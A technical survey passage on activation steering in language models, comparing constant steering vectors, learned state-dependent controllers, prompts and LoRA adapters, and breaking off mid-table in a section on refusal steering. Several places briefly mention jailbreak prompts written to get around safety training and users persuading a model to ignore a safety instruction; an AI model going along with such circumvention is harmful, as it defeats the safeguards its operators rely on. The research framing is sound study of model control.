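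In practice, a controller has to infer the prompt's type. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 90% of the prompts of each type, and an engineer writes a gate that uses strength 2 when the probe predicts A and 0 when it predicts B. The average score is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83 for type A prompts and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895 for type B prompts. The gate's overall average is 0.8625, which is 72% of the possible gain over the constant strength.

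A learned policy that reads only the same verdict cannot do better than the gate. After a verdict of A, 90% of the prompts are type A, so the expected scores at strengths 0, 1 and 2 are 0.275, 0.62 and 0.85. After a verdict of B, they are 0.875, 0.78 and 0.45. The gate already picks the strength with the highest expected score in both cases, and choosing at random between strengths would only mix in lower scores. Training therefore cannot raise such a policy's score above 0.8625, and the remaining 0.0625 has to come from better observation.

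The probe's confidence might supply some of it. Suppose the probe is always right on four fifths of prompts and guesses at random on the rest, which also makes it 90% accurate. A controller that detects when the probe is guessing can use strength 1 on those prompts, where it then scores 0.70 instead of 0.6125, raising its overall score to 0.88. A policy could learn this from scores, but a hand-written rule with a middle setting for doubtful cases would do equally well.

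Training helps more when the obvious rule is wrong. With a probe that is right only 60% of the time, the gate scores 0.675, less than the constant. The best rule is now to use strength 2 when the probe outputs A and strength 1 when it outputs B, which scores 0.71. An engineer who assumed that harmless prompts need no steering would miss this rule. Trying all nine pairs of strengths would also find it. The case for a trained policy is strongest when the controller takes thousands of numbers as input and makes a new choice at each token, because nobody can then try every combination.

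A learned controller can perform badly if its training scores are wrong. Suppose the scorer counts every refusal as safe and gives type B replies 1.00 at strength 2 instead of 0.40. A policy trained on those scores would use strength 2 for everything, and its true score would be 0.65. A constant strength tuned with the same scorer would fail in the same way, while the hand-set gate's true score would still be 0.8625.

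Robot experiments allow the same calculation with measured success rates. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the shift in activations that reinforcement learning had produced in π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and added it to the original model at four strengths. The best strength was 0.5 on one set of simulated tasks, 1 on a second and 2 on a third. Averaged over the three sets, the model completed 87.7% of tasks without steering and 91.3% at the best single strength. Choosing the best strength for each set raises the average to 93.0%. A lookup table with three entries would be enough to gain those extra 1.7 points.

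### A model that gets stuck in loops

The best intervention plausibly varies from token to token in the small reasoning model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Steering it away from repetition should help when it is in a loop, but could disrupt reasoning that is going well. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics by editing its weights without gradients. The edit raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

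Editing weights is not steering, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, point out that this edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the current activations. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the details. At every token, each of two edited layers adds an extra

(v · h) u

to the residual stream. Here h is the layer's internal activation and u is a fixed direction, the difference in means between looping and productive texts. The vector v does the controller's job: it turns the activation into a strength. Astra found u in 15 minutes and spent about eight hours finding v by trial and error.

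Barry replaced that search with a fit to labelled data. He marked tokens in the model's own output as looping or productive, then used linear programming to look for the smallest v that would push strongly on looping tokens and barely on productive ones. With Astra's direction, the fitted v scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit, and changed an eighth as many weights. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, it scored slightly lower, 59.7% against 61.9%. Fitting to labels saved work here without clearly improving the result. Wang and colleagues did report an improvement. They kept Astra's direction and trained a "sensing vector", which changed how the state determines the strength of the push. That comes close to the comparison that advocates of learning need.

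A constant edit can also perform well on this problem. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained small weight edits on the model's own correct answers. Training concentrated the edits on channels whose values hardly vary, so an edit confined to those channels amounts to adding a constant vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit. With 4,096 thinking tokens, Syed's trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's state-dependent edit scored 6.7%. With 32,768, Syed's scored about 45.7% and Astra's 52.1%. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2%.

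The two edits differ in their layers, directions and training data, as well as in whether they react to the state, so these scores do not show how much adapting helps by itself. They do suggest that a constant push and a state-dependent push can fix different parts of the same problem.

### Credit assignment

A language model may write hundreds of tokens before anyone scores the result. Credit assignment means working out which decisions led to that score. Contrastive vectors largely leave out this step, because they are computed by comparing the activations that accompany good and bad outcomes, without identifying which action led to each outcome.

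Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, built a small example in which this goes wrong. A neural network moves a piece across a grid from a start square to a goal by either an upper or a lower route. The network learned only to reach the goal and takes the upper route 43% of the time. The task is to make it prefer one route without retraining.

The network sees only the current position. At the start square, its hidden activation h is therefore the same whether the piece is about to go up or down, and the contrast between the two routes is

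h⁺ − h⁻ = h − h = 0

The activations differ after the first move, so averaging over whole routes gives a nonzero vector. But this vector reflects being on the upper route, and adding it at the start won't necessarily make the network go up.

Policy Gradient Steering (PGS) asks instead how h would have to change to make a rewarded action more likely:

v = E[ρ (G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)]

This is the policy gradient from the introduction to reinforcement learning above, except that the derivative is with respect to an activation rather than the trainable numbers. G is the reward from that step onwards, a is the action, and o is the observation. The factor ρ corrects for actions that came from a different policy, and equals 1 when they came from the network itself.

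To see why the result is not zero, suppose there are only two actions, and the network scores each by multiplying h by that action's vector, w_up or w_down. If the probability of going up is 0.43 and of going down is 0.57, the gradient for going up is 0.57(w_up − w_down), and the gradient for going down is −0.43(w_up − w_down). Let the upper route earn +1 and the lower route −1, with b = 0. The two minus signs in the second term cancel, so the terms add up, and v points from "down" towards "up" even though both routes began with the same h.

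PGS averages these gradients over all recorded steps into one vector, v, and adds the same αv wherever the piece is. The KL divergence this causes is roughly ½α²vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to changes in h. A limit on KL therefore determines α.

Poupart and colleagues compared PGS with fine-tuning and three existing steering methods: CAA, COAST and K-Steer. CAA is the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. COAST transforms the activations using patterns from the two kinds of run. K-Steer trains a classifier on activations and uses it to choose the direction in which to push each new activation. The table gives the share of runs that took the requested route after fitting on either 20 of the network's own runs or one demonstration of each route.

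| Method | Upper, 20 runs | Lower, 20 runs | Upper, 2 demonstrations | Lower, 2 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% | 45% | 57% |
| CAA | 41% | 52% | 40% | 55% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% | 45% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% | 78% | 86% |
| PGS | 82% | 83% | 82% | 83% |

K-Steer's failure shows that a controller can be learned and state-dependent and still fail if its training signal leaves out the decision it has to make. Its classifier was trained on labels for whole routes, which contain no information about the action at the start square.

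The comparison with trained adapters was much closer. With each method's strength set to produce a KL divergence of about 0.1, fine-tuning took the upper route 83% of the time, PGS 80%, ReFT 77% and LoRA 75%. These figures varied by 3 to 7 points between fits, and LoRA overshot the target, with a KL of 0.138. PGS stored 32 numbers, compared with 66 for ReFT, 76 for LoRA and 484 for fine-tuning.

PGS learns a constant vector, so it is not a learned controller, and Poupart and colleagues tested it only on policies that play games. ReFT and LoRA make edits that vary with the input, but this variation brought no visible benefit on this task. That is unsurprising, because the only preference to instil concerned one choice at one square.

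Even here, the constant vector has a side effect. At the start square, PGS fitted to two demonstrations raised the probability of going up from 42% to 73%. In the square directly above the goal, where the piece needs to go down, the same vector cut the probability of going down from 93% to 75%. Either a controller or a one-line rule that steered only at the start would avoid this drop.

Poupart and colleagues steered Maia-1500, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players rated 1500. They fitted one adaptation for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. They measured the gain as the average rise in the log probability of the correct move on new puzzles, and the combined gain as that rise with all three adaptations switched on.

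| Method | Stored numbers | Gain alone | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 |
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 |

A gain of 0.403 multiplies the probability of the correct move by about 1.5. However, the methods did not always rank in the same order. On Maia-1100, which imitates weaker players, PGS had the smallest gain of the four. These comparisons also leave out the contrastive methods, so they do not show whether CAA fails in chess as it does on the grid.

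The football results were less reliable. PGS raised one simulated team's completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, compared with 32.0 for LoRA, 16.0 for ReFT and 4.8 for fine-tuning. The PGS figure varied by 16 passes from match to match. When Poupart and colleagues fitted PGS to another team's own matches to encourage passing, that team's completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2.

The zero-contrast argument applies only partly to language models. Two replies sampled from one prompt have identical activations until their first differing token, so a contrast taken just before that token would also be zero. But Panickssery and colleagues take activations at an answer letter already in the text, and the resulting vectors do change what the model writes next. For some behaviours, the activations that follow a choice apparently resemble those that produce it, which need not be true of the small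 grid network.

Training a constant steering vector can work well in language models. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer on four base models and tested them on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The vectors matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and in several cases exceeded it. A state-dependent controller therefore has to beat a trained constant vector, not just an untrained difference in means.

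### One vector, four behaviours

Many hand-designed rules are based on the assumption that a larger α produces more of the same behaviour. This assumption fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. On this view, moving further along a direction intensifies its concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts.

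*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples. In the first, a single vector trained by gradient descent steers a language model for a different task at each of four strengths. In the second, two trained vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave oddly, and ordinary steering vectors may not behave that way. Hewitt replies that a difference in means is no more natural than a trained vector, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. That is reasonable, but the experiments show only that such directions exist, not how often researchers find them by accident. In Poupart and colleagues' chess tests, three separately fitted vectors worked well together, with an average gain twice that of each vector alone.

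Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether ordinary steering vectors encode the concepts they are named after. If a vector does, breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance would explain. The result supports Hewitt's warning that a vector can steer well without encoding the concept it is named after. It does not show that such vectors switch from one behaviour to another as α grows.

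Hewitt's four-task vector is mainly an argument for careful tuning. Once the four strengths are known, a table listing them is enough to operate it. It would be risky to test strengths 1 and 3 and assume that strength 2 will produce something in between. A rule that sets the strength in proportion to how far a reply has drifted, as *Steering When Necessary* does, could apply strengths that nobody has tested. With a vector like Hewitt's, doubling the drift might trigger a different behaviour instead of a stronger correction.

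A learned controller that outputs a continuous strength has the same problem. It may pick values that rarely came up in training, and a reward that measures only the intended behaviour will not detect unintended effects. A controller could learn to jump between safe strengths, but an engineer could also restrict a hand-written rule to strengths that passed a test.

The case for learning is stronger for the vector than for the controller. Hewitt argues from earlier experiments that vectors trained by gradient descent steer more effectively than differences in means and better preserve the quality of the text. As with PGS, this is not a reason to train the controller.

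### Data, observation and overfitting

A controller that adapts needs more data than a constant, because it has to find the best intervention separately for each kind of state. Suppose each reply in the two-type example either passes or fails. After a verdict of B, replies pass 87.5% of the time at strength 0 and 78% at strength 1. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 125 scored replies at each strength, all after a verdict of B. A neural network can share what it learns between similar states, so it needs less data if states that look similar need similar interventions.

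*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* used a toy classification task to compare fixed vectors with an added vector that depends linearly on the current activation. The state-dependent vector did better when steering required a more complex transformation, but it used data less efficiently on easy tasks. Training a fixed vector can take very little data and compute. Syed needed only 50 examples and a few minutes on one GPU, and PGS in chess improved little after 10 puzzles per tactic and not at all after 40.

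Reinforcement learning at every token adds to the training required. If a 300-token reply receives one score at the end, a basic policy gradient gives all 300 interventions the same credit, including those that did nothing. The controller has to try different choices over many replies before their effects can be told apart. In Cho and colleagues' system, the policy chooses from about 16,000 features at each token.

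That policy also reads only one activation per token, and more training cannot recover information missing from that activation, just as no policy in the two-type example could correct for the probe's mistakes. A hand-designed rule that reads the same activation has the same limit. Partial observation is therefore a reason to give any controller better inputs before making it more complex.

A controller with thousands of parameters is more likely to overfit than trained constants are, but even the constants should be tested on new problems. *Label-free steering* (2026) used reinforcement learning without correct answers to train constant vectors on the 500 problems of MATH-500, then measured accuracy on the same problems. The vectors could not be fitted directly to the correct answers, but the accuracy still does not show how well they work on other problems.

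Steering also changes the activations that a controller later receives. Barry's labelled tokens came from the unedited model, but the fitted controller acts on activations that its own earlier steering has altered. Reinforcement learning can avoid this mismatch by training the controller on text generated while it is steering. A hand-written rule tuned on recorded activations has the same mismatch, but it has only a few settings, which an engineer can adjust after rerunning the steered model.

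## The case that prompts or trained adapters make a separate controller unnecessary

An engineer who only wants a model to behave differently may not need to modify its activations. A plain instruction, or a small adapter trained on examples of the behaviour, might be enough. On this view, comparing a learned controller only with a constant vector or a hand-written rule is too weak a test, because it omits the simplest alternative, an instruction in the prompt.

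### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, adapters and steering on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. A language model supplied the training examples, and each method that needed training used up to 144 per concept. The tests covered two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The detection test measures how well a method separates texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately hard to classify because they use a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

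In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work the concept into its answer. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating the concept until the answer becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

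| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (low-rank ReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
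| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting's lead over LoReFT was larger on the larger model. At layer 20, prompting scored 0.731 to LoReFT's 0.722 on the 2B model, and 1.075 to 0.777 on the 9B model. Both models date from 2024, and if larger and newer models follow instructions better, prompting would be even harder to beat on them.

The probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was almost useless as a steering direction. A controller can therefore use a good probe to determine when to steer, but it may need a steering vector from another source.

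AxBench did not test the controllers described in the previous two sections. Every activation-steering method in the table adds a vector at one strength per concept, and only the adapters make changes that vary with the input. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that AxBench's concept labels, which come from SAE features, are often very fine-grained, and that AxBench samples its test prompts instead of designing them for each concept. A model can mention a concept when told to, but an instruction may help less with a failure such as the repetition loops that GPT-6 Astra's weight edit reduced.

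### How later methods changed the ranking

SAE steering improved first. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features mostly detect patterns in the input, while others promote particular words in the output, and few do both. The paper's test for the second kind amplifies a feature while the model reads a neutral phrase and checks whether the words associated with that feature become more likely. Dropping features that failed this test raised the SAE score at layer 20 of the 9B model to 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602.

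Part of that rise was there without the filter, since their unfiltered run scored 0.293 and AxBench had reported 0.191. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature failed, and those may be the harder concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. With these new concepts, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but still scored below prompting. They also found that the judge gave a zero to some answers that matched the concept. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

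Choosing which feature to steer is still partly guesswork. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) can partly predict how strongly a feature must be steered from the SAE's weights alone, though the prediction weakens in deep layers.

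Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, overtook prompting by copying it. They ran a model with and without a steering prompt on the same reply and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. An instruction, in other words, already produces state-dependent steering, computed by the model's own attention. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), trains a direction z and a gate to reproduce those changes without the prompt:

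h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here w and b are trained, and the user sets the overall strength α. The table compares scores for steering at layer 20 of the 9B model, except for the all-layer methods, which steer throughout the network. HyperSteer is a large network that turns a description of a concept into a steering vector.

| Method | Does the edit vary with the state? | Score |
|---|---|---|
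| PSR, all layers | yes | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | yes | 1.091 |
| Prompting | yes, through attention | 1.075 |
| Constant vectors trained like PSR, all layers | no | 1.053 |
| Constant vector trained like PSR, one layer | no | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | yes | 0.900 |
| ReFT-r1 | no | 0.630 |
| LoRA | yes | 0.602 |
| SAE feature, filtered by Arad and colleagues | no | 0.546 |

Most of the improvement over ReFT-r1 came from imitating the prompt's activations and from steering at every layer. The gate added 0.067 when every layer was steered and nothing when only one was. Prompting kept an advantage on harder instructions. On tasks with formatting requirements, it beat every PSR variant on two of four models, by nearly 14 points on Gemma-2-9B.

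### DIAL and adjustable instructions

Prompts lack a precise volume control. A user who asks for a short answer may get one that is too short, and asking for "level 1.5 out of 2" does not reliably help. *DIAL* (2026) starts from a known way to adjust an instruction's influence, classifier-free guidance. At every token the model computes two distributions, one with the instruction and one without, and combines them:

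p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

Suppose the instruction is to write like Shakespeare and the next word can only be "thou" or "you". The probability of "thou" is 10% without the instruction and 50% with it. The formula gives "thou" a probability of 25% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 (the same as with ordinary prompting), and 90% at α = 2. The drawback is that the model has to run twice for every token.

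DIAL trains an adapter to imitate these mixtures in a single run. The language model stays frozen, and the adapter for Gemma-2-9B has 20.6 million parameters. At each token, it reads the instruction, the current activation and the last 16 steered activations, then outputs a direction u and a threshold τ that depends on α. The edit is

h′ = h + max(0, τ(α) − u·h) u

followed by an adjustment to the vector's length. This is the smallest push that reaches a minimum score, as in LiSeCo, except that a network now generates the probe and the limit at every token. Training samples α between 0.5 and 2 and needs only instructions and requests, with no labelled replies.

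On concepts absent from its training, DIAL scored 1.036 on the AxBench measure, prompting scored 1.060, and the two together scored 1.218. The concept rating rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 as α increased from 0.5 to 2. DIAL alone was much weaker than prompting on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, where Gemma-2-9B satisfied 53.8% of prompts with DIAL at the highest setting and 72.8% with ordinary prompting. Combining DIAL with prompting raised the score to 76.9% at α = 1, and the combination beat prompting alone on five of the six models tested.

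Running classifier-free guidance directly, which applies a hand-written formula to two prompts, did about as well as the combination on IFEval, reaching 78.0% on Gemma at its best setting. The trained controller's advantage there was speed. Gemma with DIAL kept 96% to 99% of its normal throughput on a standard serving system, compared with 41% to 86% for guidance.

DIAL supports either side. It is a small adapter that follows a written instruction, which fits the argument that a separate controller is unnecessary. But it is also a learned controller, since it sets the size and direction of an edit from the model's state. It performed best when combined with a prompt.

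### Side effects

AxBench scores only the concept, relevance and fluency, so a method can top it and still make the model worse at arithmetic. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They plotted an equally weighted average of eleven kinds of damage against how strongly the output expressed the concept. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage. PSR, which beats prompting on AxBench, no longer did so when damage was counted.

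The figures for the 2B model show how well adapters perform. Each figure is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, measured on 50 concepts with English prompts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

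This evidence supports the case for prompts much better than the case for adapters. Prompting did the least damage. LoRA and LoReFT look like weaker settings of PSR, with a smaller gain and a smaller loss, so choosing an adapter over a controller offers no obvious improvement. Prompting also transferred best to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, where it kept its full advantage over the unsteered model. LoRA and PSR kept about 92% of theirs, and difference in means kept 46%.

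Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering when someone wants more of a concept than a prompt will produce. The trained methods generally did less damage than the untrained ones for the same effect. This favours training the intervention, though it doesn't show how much adapting to the state helps on its own.

### A rank-1 LoRA already steers by state

Part of the dispute between adapters and controllers is about names. Take a linear layer that turns an input x into Wx. A rank-1 LoRA update adds the product of a column u and a row vᵀ to the weight matrix, so the output becomes

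(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u

A rank-one LoRA update adds (v·x)u to a layer's output. This is the steering equation with direction u and a strength, v·x, that depends on the input. GPT-6 Astra's weight edit has the same form. With v = (1, 0, 2), an input of (2, −1, 0.5) gives v·x = 3 and a push of 3u. An input of (−1, 1, 0.5) gives zero, so there is no push, and (−2, 0, 0.5) gives −1, which reverses the direction. A rank-8 LoRA adds eight such terms, each with its own direction and linear controller.

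Constant steering can also be described as a change to a layer's parameters. A linear layer may have a bias, a vector it adds whatever the input, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes ordinary activation steering as a change to that bias. LoRA changes the weight matrix, and unrestricted fine-tuning of the layer changes both. A change to the weights can still act much like a bias, as Syed's edits for the looping Qwen model did.

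PSR's gate closely resembles a rank-1 LoRA. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a rank-1 LoRA on a square matrix has 8,192 parameters, and PSR at one layer has one more, the offset b. Together with the max(0, ·), this offset lets PSR switch off over a whole region of states, whereas a rank-1 LoRA's strength is zero only where v·x is exactly zero. An engineer can fold a LoRA into the weights, but the max(0, ·) has to run as a separate step.

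The equivalence also holds for steering the residual stream only when the adapted layer writes directly to the stream. A LoRA on the matrix that computes attention queries steers the queries instead and affects the stream only indirectly. In addition, a LoRA's steering strength is linear in the current input, whereas a separate controller can keep a memory, as DIAL does, or choose one feature out of thousands. The remaining practical question is whether such additions improve the output.

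*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives activation edits that match a small weight update to first order, but warns that the match may fail for large updates. Its edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Training weights and activation edits together did better than training either alone, which suggests that neither fully replaces the other.

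### Evidence from image generators

Even if a LoRA contains a controller, training may not make use of it. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) state the rank-1 equivalence and then test how much the input-dependent part matters. They studied transformers that generate images by removing noise over many steps. Reinforcement learning had already improved these models at tasks such as drawing requested words, which seems to require a different change for each prompt.

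In one study, researchers froze an image model and trained constant vectors to make its outputs match those of an improved version of the same model. The vectors varied with the layer and the stage of generation but were identical for every prompt. Across six image models, they recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million parameters, against 18.8 million in the LoRA trained by reinforcement learning. Averaging the activation differences, the usual way to make a steering vector, recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain, so the vectors had to be trained.

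A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors had no detectable advantage on most of the models, and on one video generator it did worse, recovering 69.7% of the gain while the vectors recovered 111.9%. But when ordinary supervised training had taught the model to draw a new person, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain and the same-size LoRA recovered more. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards things it can already do. The network itself turns the constant push from the vectors into a prompt-specific change, largely when image tokens attend to the text. When the researchers made the image tokens attend to unsteered text instead, only 20.5% of the gain in drawing words remained.

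The algebra applies unchanged to language models, which use the same kind of linear layer, but the experimental result is less certain to apply. Sinii and colleagues' constant vectors matched full fine-tuning on mathematics, which agrees well with that result, and in Poupart and colleagues' grid game the input-dependent adapters had no visible advantage over a constant. On AxBench, however, the gated PSR beat trained constants when both steered all layers. Attention in language models could also make the effect of a constant vector depend on the prompt, but Meral and colleagues traced that mechanism only in an image model.

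If steering at a constant strength recovers most of the gains from reinforcement learning, state-dependent strength has little left to add on those tasks, whether it comes from a LoRA's built-in controller or a separate one. A benefit seems more likely on tasks that teach the model something new.

### What survives training

Ostermann and colleagues treat steering as a form of adaptation, which they define as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They recommend weight changes when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, prompts for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are local, conditional or temporary. The usual reasons for preferring steering are that an operator can remove, scale, combine and log it without changing the weights. Most of these reasons come from work on constant vectors, and training a controller weakens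 some of them.

A trained controller leaves the model's original weights unchanged, which is an advantage over full fine-tuning but not over a LoRA stored as a separate file. The operator can remove either the controller or the LoRA by not loading it, unless someone has merged the LoRA into the model.

Adjustable strength remains a reason to use a separate controller if the controller was trained for it. Doubling a controller's output or a LoRA's update may produce a state that did not occur in training. DIAL reduces this problem by training across the full range of its strength setting, though its highest settings can still make replies less coherent. A prompt has no such multiplier, and classifier-free guidance adds one but requires a second run of the model.

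Combination suffers more. Two constant vectors at the same layer simply add up, whichever comes first, although their effects on the text may still interfere. Suppose instead that two controllers act in turn, each with a strength read from the current activation. The first pushes by s₁ = v₁·h along u₁. The second then reads the altered activation, and its strength is

v₂·(h + s₁u₁) = v₂·h + s₁(v₂·u₁)

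If s₁ = 3, v₂·h = 1 and v₂·u₁ = 0.5, the second controller pushes with strength 2.5 instead of 1. The extra term vanishes only when v₂ is perpendicular to u₁, which separate training does not ensure. LoRAs in successive layers have the same problem, and Ostermann and colleagues note that combining several of them cleanly remains difficult. Combining a controller with a prompt has worked better. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests, adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy on all four models but made their text somewhat less coherent. On Phi-3-mini, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 89.8%.

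Steering also acts at every token, an advantage over prompting that training does not remove. An instruction given once can lose influence as a conversation gets longer, and a malicious user may persuade the model to ignore it. This matters more for a safety rule than for a writing style.

A log of constant steering needs only one vector and one number to reconstruct the whole intervention. A log of a trained gate needs a number for every token. It shows when the gate opened and how far, but not why, because that depends on thousands of trained weights. Ostermann and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour in this way can give a false sense of understanding it, and that interventions that vary during use make it harder to determine who or what is responsible for an output. A rank-1 LoRA is no more opaque than a trained gate, since software could also record v·x at every token. A prompt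 is the easiest of the three to read, but its text does not show which tokens it changed, and finding out requires a second run without it.

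## Does a trained gate choose steering strength better than a fixed one?

A gate is only useful if the best strength varies between inputs. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much it varies. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 everyday prompts, using two kinds of vector and up to 45 strengths, producing 1.42 million replies. A judge model labelled each reply as understeered (the concept is missing), oversteered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently) or successful. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600.

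For every model and vector type, the success rate rose with strength and then fell. Overall, 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and vector type. These averages include many poorly chosen strengths, so careful tuning can do better. Steering succeeded least often for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, at 7% to 15%. For behaviours such as asking a clarifying question, the success rate was 13% to 30%.

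The range of strengths that worked varied a great deal between concepts and less between prompts. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a narrow band, while others had a wide working range. Vectors taken from probes needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors on two of the models. An engineer usually knows the concept in advance and can look up a strength tuned for it, so only variation between prompts or tokens calls for a controller, such as a gate, that reacts to the model as it runs.

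Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome early. The model writes six tokens with steering on, then processes the same tokens with steering off. The text is identical, so any difference in activations comes from the steering. The classifier, a set of decision trees, uses measurements of that difference at several layers to predict one of the three labels. Its macro-F1, which averages precision and recall over the labels and equals 1 for perfect prediction, was about 0.80 for difference-in-means vectors on concepts from its training set. On new concepts it was about 0.72.

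So the activations contain information about whether a strength will work. But the classifier needs a short trial of each candidate strength, so it speeds up a search rather than predicting the strength directly from the prompt. Testing ten candidates would take 60 steered tokens and ten unsteered passes, whereas an ordinary search would generate and judge ten full replies. Fan and colleagues report near-optimal results from the faster search, using a small fraction of the usual decoding compute.

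Steering was wanted on all of their prompts. With refusal, however, the right strength for a harmless request is zero, so a gate can improve much more on a fixed strength.

### Weighted Activation Steering

The trained gate of Hegazy and colleagues, Weighted Activation Steering, uses a refusal direction that comes from the model's vocabulary. They averaged the output vectors of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", subtracted the average for phrases such as "Sure" and "Of course", and scaled the result to length 1. At layer l the model then gets

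h′ = h + 2 · s · w_l · d

where d is that direction, s is the overall strength from the controller and w_l is its weight for the layer. The factor of 2 is the global constant, which they chose on validation data. The push applies at every layer and to every token of the reply.

The controller is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On Llama-3.1-8B it takes in the activations of the last ten layers at the final prompt token, or 40,960 numbers, so it has about 42 million parameters. That is twice the size of DIAL's adapter and about half a percent of the language model. The loss is

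L = ½ · mean over harmful prompts of (s − 1)² + ½ · mean over benign prompts of s²

Setting s to the probability that the label is 1 minimizes the squared error against labels of 0 and 1. Training therefore produces a classifier of harmful prompts, and the method uses its predicted probability as the steering strength. The loss does not depend on what the steered model writes, and a person still has to set the global constant.

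The harmful examples came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, and the benign ones from Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions. The two datasets differ in style as well as harmfulness, so the controller could have reduced its loss partly by telling them apart by style. It still generalized to three other sets of prompts. ToxicChat contains toxic messages from real users, the jailbreak set contains prompts written to get around safety training, and AdvBench contains plainly harmful requests. The table gives results on Llama-3.1-8B, with refusal rates in the first three columns and accuracy in the last two.

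| Method | ToxicChat | Jailbreaks | AdvBench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
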